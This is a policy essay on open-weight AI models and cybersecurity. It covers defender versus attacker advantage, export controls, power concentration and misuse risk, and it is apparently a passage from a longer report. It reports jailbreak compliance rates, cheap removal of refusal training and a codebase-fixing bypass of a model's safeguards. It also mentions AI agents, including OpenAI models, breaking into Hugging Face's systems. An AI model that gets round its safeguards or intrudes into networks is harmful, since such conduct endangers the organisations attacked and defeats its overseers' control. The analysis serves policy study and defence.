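The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance aims to protect networks by developing and sharing open tools, according to CCTV-4, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel. NSFOCUS's results suggest that this could help more than another slightly better model. A small team that can download GLM-5.3 still needs software that divides a large program into manageable parts, runs tests safely and discards duplicate reports. Shared tools would save each team from building its own. Attackers can use many of these tools too, though a tool that writes and tests repairs is more useful to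 a defender than one that produces crashes.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own private code before releasing it, and they have the logs that record what an intruder did. When they fix a flaw in shared software, no attacker can use that flaw on machines that install the fix. An attacker who finds a flaw has to keep it secret to go on using it.

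But a defender has to deal with many flaws, while an attacker may need only one. Sorting real flaws from false alarms also takes considerable work. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a result from the CyberGym paper in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine new flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, may have to do this checking without extra staff.

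It also matters whether defenders get a model before attackers do. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. UK AISI separately found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, while open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind. Defenders with early access to closed models therefore have a head start, but it is shrinking. Publishing weights gives everyone else, including attackers, access at the same time. Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing the weights, which suggests that it accepts the value of a head start.

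A head start helps only if people use it to repair their systems. Once a supplier publishes a repair, an attacker can compare the old and new code to learn where the flaw was. Customers who have not installed the repair are exposed for:

exposed time = day the customer installs the repair − day the attacker has a working attack

Suppose a company installs repairs after 30 days and an expert takes 20 days to write an attack. The company is exposed for ten days. If a model cuts the attacker's work to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days and would have to install the repair by day 11 to limit its exposure to ten days. A model that helped the supplier find the flaw doesn't make the company install the repair any sooner.

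Anthropic's tests suggest that this is already a practical problem. Its researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the model combined the two flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. This was also one success by skilled researchers, so it does not show how often ordinary criminals would succeed. But even if most attempts failed, they would be cheap to repeat.

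Chrome updates itself on most computers, which shortens the time users are exposed to a known flaw. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to approve an update, and many home routers never receive one. Publishing a model that is good at hacking is therefore safer for users of well-maintained services than for people who depend on old equipment.

Tests of attacking ability can also make defenders look worse off than they are. UK AISI and CAISI had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At Hugging Face, an AI-assisted alarm caught a more capable attacking agent, but only after it had spent a weekend moving through the company's systems.

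Cost also limits how much defenders gain. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs about 753 gigabytes of memory, or roughly half that if compressed. Hugging Face had suitable hardware. A reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could use a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model instead, but nobody has shown how well that would have worked on the same log. Smaller organisations can use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API for $1.40 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is cheap, but they have to send their data to Z.ai. Renting hardware to run a private copy costs more and requires someone who can set it up.

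Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Like Delangue, he has a commercial interest in his side of the argument. Anthropic's researchers concede that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders too, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has measured the net effect. Measuring it would require tracking a set of flaws and recording when defenders and attackers found each one and when most users had installed the patch.

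Without those figures, the case for publishing is strongest for models that are good at reading logs, checking bug reports and writing fixes but poor at building complete attacks. GLM-5.2 roughly fit that description. GLM-5.3 is more useful to skilled defenders, but it also does more of the work for unskilled attackers, and publishing it doesn't make the slowest customers update any faster.

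## Concentration of power

People who argue that open weights disperse power worry more about what a model's owner might do with it than about what a criminal might do. A company or government that alone controlled a far more capable system could read a whole population's messages, break into rivals' networks, or replace the officials who might have refused an unlawful order. It could also cut off service to people it disliked. Tang Jie's memo and the American open letter both present published weights as a protection. How much protection the weights provide depends on whether the concern is control over using a model, modifying it, cutting other people off from it, or building the next one.

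### What a download disperses

| Power | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model | Customers whom the developer accepts | Anyone with the hardware, or with a host willing to rent it out |
| Modify it | The developer, and customers within limits it sets | Anyone with the hardware and the skill |
| Cut others off | The developer, and any government that can give it orders | Nobody, for copies people already hold |
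| Build the next one | Developers with chips, data and money | Mostly the same developers |

Everyone who downloads an open model gets the same quality, but the number of copies they can run depends on their hardware. A clinic with one suitable server can run one copy, while a government with 10,000 servers can run 10,000 copies day and night. If the danger is that a large AI workforce gives its owner power over people without one, publishing the weights may help the government more than the clinic.

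The power to build the next model depends even more on hardware. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that an advanced chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run needs:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 580,000 chip-days

That is about 5,800 chips running for 100 days, not counting experiments and failed attempts. A company can avoid some of this work by starting from published weights, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 partly on Kimi K2.5. But a company that wants a model well beyond the published one still has to pay for a training run of this kind.

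The Chinese laboratories are themselves short of computing power. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has covered certain overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. Some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), a person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, was already late, and one source thought the rule could delay it into 2027. The US government may therefore be able to delay the successor to Kimi K3, even though it cannot take back copies of K3 itself.

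Domestic chips may eventually weaken this hold. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, though the shift could make the Chinese industry less vulnerable over time. If that happens, the power to build frontier models will spread from American companies to a few Chinese ones because of Huawei's chips, not because of published weights.

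### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best evidence that hosted access is precarious comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people were using the recalled model.

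Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen this technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) further explains the government's concern, reporting that Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that people could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models.

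Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026), about 100 American organisations according to Engadget. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

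Nobody could have interrupted access to the copies of Qwen that companies already had on their own disks. A foreign hospital that had built its record-keeping around Fable 5 had to stop or switch models at once, with no say in the decision. A government that can interrupt a service can also decide who gets it back first, and when access returned in stages, it chose American organisations.

Open weights give less protection than the contrast suggests. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers had to use a weaker model but did not lose service. Switching to an open model would probably have lowered quality too. Many users of open models also rent them from a cloud company, which can close their accounts, although they can take the same model to another host. A government can also forbid organisations under its authority to run a Chinese model, and a law-abiding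 bank, for example, would then delete the file even though it still worked.

### Dispersal among states

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, presented two AI tools at a conference in Beijing. Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos", searches for software vulnerabilities, and Yitianzhen automates defence. He said that a weapon that can change the balance between attack and defence "cannot be held only by others" (The Straits Times, *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos*, 2026). By "others" he meant the Americans, whom he accused elsewhere in the speech of seeking an "absolute monopoly" over the capability.

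Zhou wanted China to match Mythos, although his remark sounds like Tang Jie's complaint about a few people owning frontier intelligence. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that he compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and argued that China needed an equivalent deterrent. Nobody who sees AI this way would want to release it to the public. Zhou described AI that finds vulnerabilities as a national strategic asset, useful for attack as well as defence. Neither report of the launch mentions published weights or code for 360's tools, so his remark is not an example of a firm practising the openness it recommends.

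The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak. Deterrence depends on each side knowing who struck, but in July Hugging Face published its account of a break-in without knowing whose agent had carried it out. A flaw in widely used software also exposes both countries until someone fixes it, whereas a country's missiles do not endanger its own cities. Zhou said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, but Reuters could not verify this. Saving those flaws as a deterrent, instead of reporting them to the people who can fix them, would leave users in both countries exposed.

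A second supplier has some value for countries without capable models of their own. If only American companies had capable models, a bank in Jakarta would need the US government's continued permission to use them. A closed Chinese alternative would let the bank bargain with both suppliers, but either government could still cut off its access. To be independent of both, the bank would need to have a model's weights on its own machines.

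Spreading open models among many users also doesn't necessarily weaken a government's power over its own citizens. For example, a Chinese dissident with a copy of DeepSeek still has to publish on platforms that the state watches. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Graham Webster (2026), a specialist in Chinese technology policy, doubts that open models threaten Communist Party rule. People in China have to pass several layers of identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster concludes that officials probably have reason to feel confident.

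### Beijing's hold on future releases

One objection is that Chinese openness lasts only as long as Beijing permits it, and this is hard to dispute. Webster thinks the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their risks unacceptable.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, set out the official position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, saying that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He presented openness as one of four views on AI. The next was to strengthen awareness of risk and "ensure security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Some listeners took his remarks on openness as a firm commitment to open weights, but Webster reads the speech as leaving the tension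 between openness and control unresolved.

Specialists writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech disagree somewhat about the motives behind it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but she is not sure he means by it what AI safety researchers do. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of open models as a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. On her reading, openness gives more people the power to use AI but also increases China's influence over which AI they use. She also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers could publish.

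The ministries were already preparing a way to restrict open source when Tang protested in his memo about rules that could take frontier intelligence back, and when Xi praised open source six days later. Reuters had reported early in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access, and a state-media account later said that drafting had begun in the first half of the year.

### The draft of 16 October

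On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI proposals. The restricted technologies would require an export licence. One ban would cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would need a licence if it met certain benchmarks. This requirement could apply to a tool like 360's.

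For large models, the draft would restrict the export of weights and other core technology if the model met any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and the largest runs had used about a fifth of it. Four models, including Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, had passed two trillion parameters. The ranking condition is the vaguest because it refers to mainstream evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model, without naming a ranking body. A small model could therefore qualify by being unusually efficient to train.

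The draft would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as a service. It would require a licence for those trained on "important data", with some exceptions.

How a restricted model reaches foreign users would matter as much as how powerful it is. The commerce ministry distinguishes several routes in its published answers to journalists.

| Route to a foreign user | Proposed treatment |
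|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version running on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, with simplified approval available |
| Other installation abroad | Licence |
| First publication of the weights | Licence, with near-automatic approval |
| Technology already public | Outside the controls |

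The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreigner uses an API, the weights stay on the Chinese company's servers, so Beijing could later interrupt the service, much as Washington interrupted Fable 5. Only publishing the weights permanently gives up this power, and the draft would at least require developers to apply before publishing.

Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry defended open source when explaining the draft, but also warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might acquire some of these technologies. The government speaks of sharing AI with the world, but it evidently does not want everyone to have every capability.

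Effective immediately and until the final list comes into force, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it, as well as any transfer already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a registration scheme in earlier revisions of the list. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of what companies must register.

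The first results were reassuring for the firms. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, the CCTV account that had praised open models for healing themselves, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed both open releases and licensing abroad (etnet, *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用*, 2026). The account said companies could carry on their commercial work "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Two approvals within a week suggest that officials did not intend to stop releases at that point. But this is a state media account of the state's own procedure, and both companies were prominent enough to get quick attention.

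The consultation closed on 15 November. Law firms were still describing the list as a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared, so it remained uncertain how automatically the "automatic" licences would be granted. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports a warning from Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke seems right to argue, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is not shutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

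If Beijing did stop new releases, existing copies would keep working but would fall behind. Taking five months as a starting point, which is within UK AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 in cybersecurity, and assuming that the frontier kept advancing and nobody improved the copies, the gap would be:

gap = 5 months + months since the last release

After a year, the copies would be 17 months behind. They would still be good enough to summarise patient notes, but they would be a poor defence against someone with the newest model. Users could be less dependent if other countries published strong models. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which includes the French company Mistral and the Indian company Sarvam, is trying to build some. Tang's argument would be stronger if open weights came from several sources rather than from a handful of laboratories under a single government.

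### The case for a few accountable developers

Some people argue instead that AI is safer when only a few companies have the most capable models. Inspectors then know where to go, regulators know whom to punish, and the companies can withdraw a dangerous model from everyone at once. The companies can also agree to slow down if the technology is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. Publishing model weights makes each of these harder.

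The suspension of Fable 5 supports this case as well as the case for dispersal. A single order took the model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours. If the model had been helping people make a pathogen, most of us would have welcomed the order. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It thought the June order failed that standard.

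The number of developers matters a great deal for an agreed pause. Suppose each developer would keep to it with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is:

P(all comply) = 0.95ⁿ

where *n* is the number of developers. With four developers this is about 81 per cent, and with 15 it is about 46 per cent. Real companies would watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. But a larger group is still harder to monitor, and each member has more rivals whose cheating it has to fear.

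Publishing weights may damage such a pause less than these numbers suggest. It gives many more people a model, but not the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model, so the number of developers who would have to agree stays fairly small. Governments could oversee those chips even if every existing model were public. Open weights mainly obstruct a pause in the use of a dangerous model, because nobody can stop people from running the copies. They also weaken a pause in training if outsiders can make a published model much more capable with modest further training.

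Defenders of openness can also ask who holds the few developers accountable. Inspectors who depend on a company for access may be reluctant to criticise it, and a government can supervise a small group of firms more easily but can also command them more easily. A closed developer can also lose control of its own systems, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI could at least stop them afterwards. These replies weaken the case for trusting a few companies without outside checks, but they don't show that publishing weights is the best check. Laws, courts and independent inspectors could restrain the same companies, and the models could still be recalled.

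### Dangers on each side

As control of AI becomes more concentrated, users face more danger from sudden loss of access and from censorship and surveillance by whoever runs the service. Published weights considerably reduce these risks for a company that can afford the hardware to run the model, but they help someone who only has a phone much less.

The worst danger from concentration is that one company or state builds a system far stronger than everyone else's and uses it to dominate them. Published weights help least against this danger because it comes from the developer's next model, which the developer can withhold if it turns out to be valuable enough, even after publishing the last one. Rivals with their own chips, or laws that bind the developer, would protect people more directly.

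Misuse by individuals becomes more dangerous as capable models spread, because each additional user might want to do harm. Accidents also become harder to contain, since thousands of operators would each have to shut down their own copies. The effects on competition between states are mixed. A second state with strong AI makes it harder for the first to coerce others, but each may then cut corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

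Popular open models can also create a concentration of their own. All Qwen derivatives started from weights that one company trained, so an inherited fault could reach hospitals and banks that share no supplier, host or government.

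## Misuse by people who download the weights

The main argument against publishing weights is that a downloaded model can help someone do serious harm and that nobody can then withdraw that help. The argument has four stated premises.

1. Some models can materially help a person carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training.
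3. Nobody monitors what people do with a copy on their own machines.
4. Nobody can recall the copies.

Conclusion: publishing the weights of such a model gives dangerous help to people whom nobody can stop from using it.

The premises about removal, monitoring and recall hold for every open-weight model, even one too weak to hurt anybody. Whether a model can materially help with serious harm depends on its abilities, so the answer changes as new models appear. The argument's unstated premise is that people who misuse the model could not have got equally good help elsewhere.

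Chinese scientists share the worry. In March 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, joined Bengio and others in Beijing in a statement that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Yao Shunyu of Tencent has similarly warned about models' cyber and biological abilities. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules because models such as GLM-5.2 were approaching the frontier.

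### How much protection the refusals give

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes refusal training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise concludes that people who host an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200, without much loss of general ability. A model 50 times larger costs more to alter, but far less than it cost to train. Only one person has to do it, because that person can publish the altered copy for people who lack the skill.

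In its *Nature* evaluation of R1, DeepSeek measured how much protection a model loses without the filters on its developer's service, even if its safety training is unchanged. It asked R1 more than 1,000 risky questions in Chinese and English, with and without the risk-control system that screens conversations on its service. It also combined the questions with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Without the risk-control system, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the plain questions and more than four in five of those with a jailbreak. With the system, both figures fell below one in ten.

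DeepSeek concluded that people who deploy open models should add similar screening. A hospital would do well to follow that advice, but someone who downloaded R1 to misuse it would not. DeepSeek's own evaluation figures therefore support the misuse argument, but they cover only a model from January 2025 and include many kinds of unsafe answers, most of them far less serious than help with a weapon.

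American testers found the same weakness around that time. CAISI reported in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models that R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models it chose for comparison.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better a year later. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and tried each model with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even when jailbreaks were used, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when the testers gave it ten exercises in turning a software flaw into an attack, without saying they meant harm, it never refused. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models, although less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

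CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights with no added filters, and ran the American models with the filters used in their public versions. This comparison is right for predicting what a malicious user would encounter, but it cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from safety training. For biology, CAISI scored whether the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Because CAISI used only prompts, its results are a lower bound on what someone willing to alter the weights could obtain.

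Better safety training in an open model still stops casual users who ask once and give up, but it does little to hinder a determined attacker. UK AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mostly when asked to reverse-engineer compiled software, but complied after a few repeated requests. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

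### What the models can do in tests

UK AISI measures models' cyber ability in two ways. One uses 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks a data analyst might manage to tasks that need ten years of security experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. The other uses simulated company networks, in which the model must carry out a many-step attack by itself. The institute then looks for the closed model whose results are similar to an open model's and counts the months between their release dates.

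Others have made the same kind of comparison with different tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on a range of subjects, including security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, uses an index that combines several cybersecurity tests.

| Open-weight model | What was compared | Lag behind closed models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
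| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The estimates agree fairly well given how differently the testers worked. UK AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also tested GLM-5.2 before any open model had time to reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so its figures do not predict how long an open model would take to do so.

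A lag of months can mean a large difference in ability when the frontier is moving fast. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in their joint test on 41 Chrome flaws, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. They also found that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on a simulated company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

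K3 was much closer to those models on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's filters block most advanced hacking answers, so K3 would have had few to learn from. If this speculation is right, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones.

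The gap looked smaller by November. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. An OpenAI model available only through a restricted programme met about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder exercise, which required using one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek and between 17 and 46 dollars with the OpenAI model.

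Concordia AI's monitoring service covers cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in American and Chinese models. Concordia sees benefits in openness, which makes the severalfold rise in its risk indices in the July 2026 edition notable. But each index combines a model's dangerous abilities with its behaviour in safety tests, so a rise can mean that models have gained dangerous abilities or that they refuse less. The abilities matter more for a model whose weights are public, since users can change how often it refuses.

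These results show that open Chinese models can do some of the work of a cyberattack, and the best of them can sometimes complete one against a small, poorly defended network. We can't infer from this how often real attackers succeed with these models, because most test networks have no one watching for intruders, and the tester has already found a way in.

### Attacks on record

The largest recorded case began on 17 October 2026, when Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a hacking group linked to China, started using ARTEX, a program that lets language models plan and run attacks. Over 11 days, a single ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). ARTEX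 ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

The number of victims is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders had been active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 were compromised, but it has only moderate confidence in some of those cases, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

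The AI mostly made familiar methods faster. A CrowdStrike executive said a human intruder typically types up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave ARTEX a stolen directory from 2022, and its keys still worked because nobody had replaced them. CrowdStrike concluded, in a report quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, that tools like this let small teams "quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously".

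Vapor Panda caused recorded harm, using DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, for much of the work. But the harm may not have resulted from publishing the weights, because press accounts of CrowdStrike's findings do not establish whether the group ran the model on its own machines or bought access through an API. If it used DeepSeek's API, the company could have noticed the traffic and closed the account, and the case is evidence of weak monitoring by a host. If it used a private copy, nobody outside the group could have noticed.

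Price may have mattered more than openness. In one intrusion the planning part of ARTEX read about 1.4 billion tokens. UK AISI estimates that a test using 100 million tokens costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developer's advertised price and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. At those rates, 14 times as many tokens would cost:

DeepSeek: 14 × $1.19 ≈ $17

Opus: 14 × $85 = $1,190

These estimates are rough, because the mix of tokens differs and nobody has said which DeepSeek model the group used. Still, an attacker with 200 targets would notice the difference, whether it rented access to DeepSeek or downloaded the model.

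CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* describes an earlier ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which the attackers stole data. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried it out. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, in which another AI framework took three to four days to gain control of a network's administrator accounts.

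The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 has obtained scripts and logs that show state-linked groups using DeepSeek to survey targets and write attack code. It says such groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* also reports that TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. New orders or more staff could also explain the increase in attacks.

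TeamT5 says DeepSeek is popular with hackers because it is fairly capable and cheap, and rarely refuses requests. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. K3 did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro in the government tests, so a ranking by tested ability would have wrongly predicted which model hackers preferred in August 2026.

### What a release adds

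Marginal risk is the harm that publishing weights adds to what people could already do with other tools:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this the standard question in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found that there was not enough research to answer it for most kinds of misuse. The question is useful because it keeps critics from blaming a model for everything its users do, and keeps developers from treating one harmless use, or one attack that would have happened anyway, as conclusive.

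The answer depends partly on who does the downloading.

| Who | What they have without the new weights | What publication adds |
|---|---|---|
| State hacking group | Trained staff, domestic models, accounts under false names | Lower cost and more privacy |
| Criminal gang | Older open models, and closed services that may ban it | A better model that nobody can take away |
| Person with little skill | Older open models and public hacking tools | Perhaps an attack that was previously beyond them |

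Vapor Panda belongs in the top row. A group that works for a state could probably get a Chinese model even if the developer kept the weights private, so Vapor Panda's campaign, the most alarming on record, is weak evidence about the marginal risk of publishing them. An increase in successful attacks by unskilled people would be stronger evidence.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On UK AISI's short tasks, the model matched closed models released that February. For those four months, people could get this level of help only from companies that could filter their requests, keep logs and close their accounts. The ability already existed, but publishing the weights let anyone use it without those controls and ended the defenders' head start.

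The extra risk from GLM-5.2 did not last long. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3 by 27 July, about six weeks after GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. Even if every copy of GLM-5.2 had then disappeared, attackers could have switched to a better model, though K3 would have cost them more to run.

However, every developer in turn can make this defence. Suppose that five companies each publish a model during one year, and that each model completes ten percentage points more of the steps in an attack than the one before. Each company can say that it added only ten points and that the next release would have come soon anyway, but together they have added 50. A company that cannot influence its rivals has some reason to consider only its own ten points, but a government that can set a rule for all five should consider the total.

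If an open model is the first to have a dangerous ability, everyone gets that ability on the same day. Defenders get no head start, and the argument that attackers could have found the same help elsewhere no longer applies.

Tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that UK AISI built to be hard to attack, suggest what such an ability might be. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the part holding the company's research in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra as $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof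 that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

If the lag stayed between four and seven months, an open model could do as well by about the middle of 2027. Organisations that read the British warning in December would have had until then to strengthen their networks. If an open model had succeeded first, they would not have had that time.

An open model may already lead on some narrower tasks. In November 2026 A Security, an Israeli company, had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in each run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, which matched or beat the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw and the closed models cost $9.54 or more. The company used its own attack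 system and did not test any Anthropic model, so the result shows a lead only over the models it tested. But Colville, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, reports that a new Moonshot model came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a leading cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous security data from its training.

The marginal risk of publishing an open model also depends on which other models an attacker can use. If closed developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are good at quickly banning attackers, the best open model may be the most capable one an attacker can get, even when it is seven months behind the strongest model. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of publishing open ones. When those safeguards work badly, publication adds less risk, but the case for keeping models closed is also weaker.

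### Closed models and other tools

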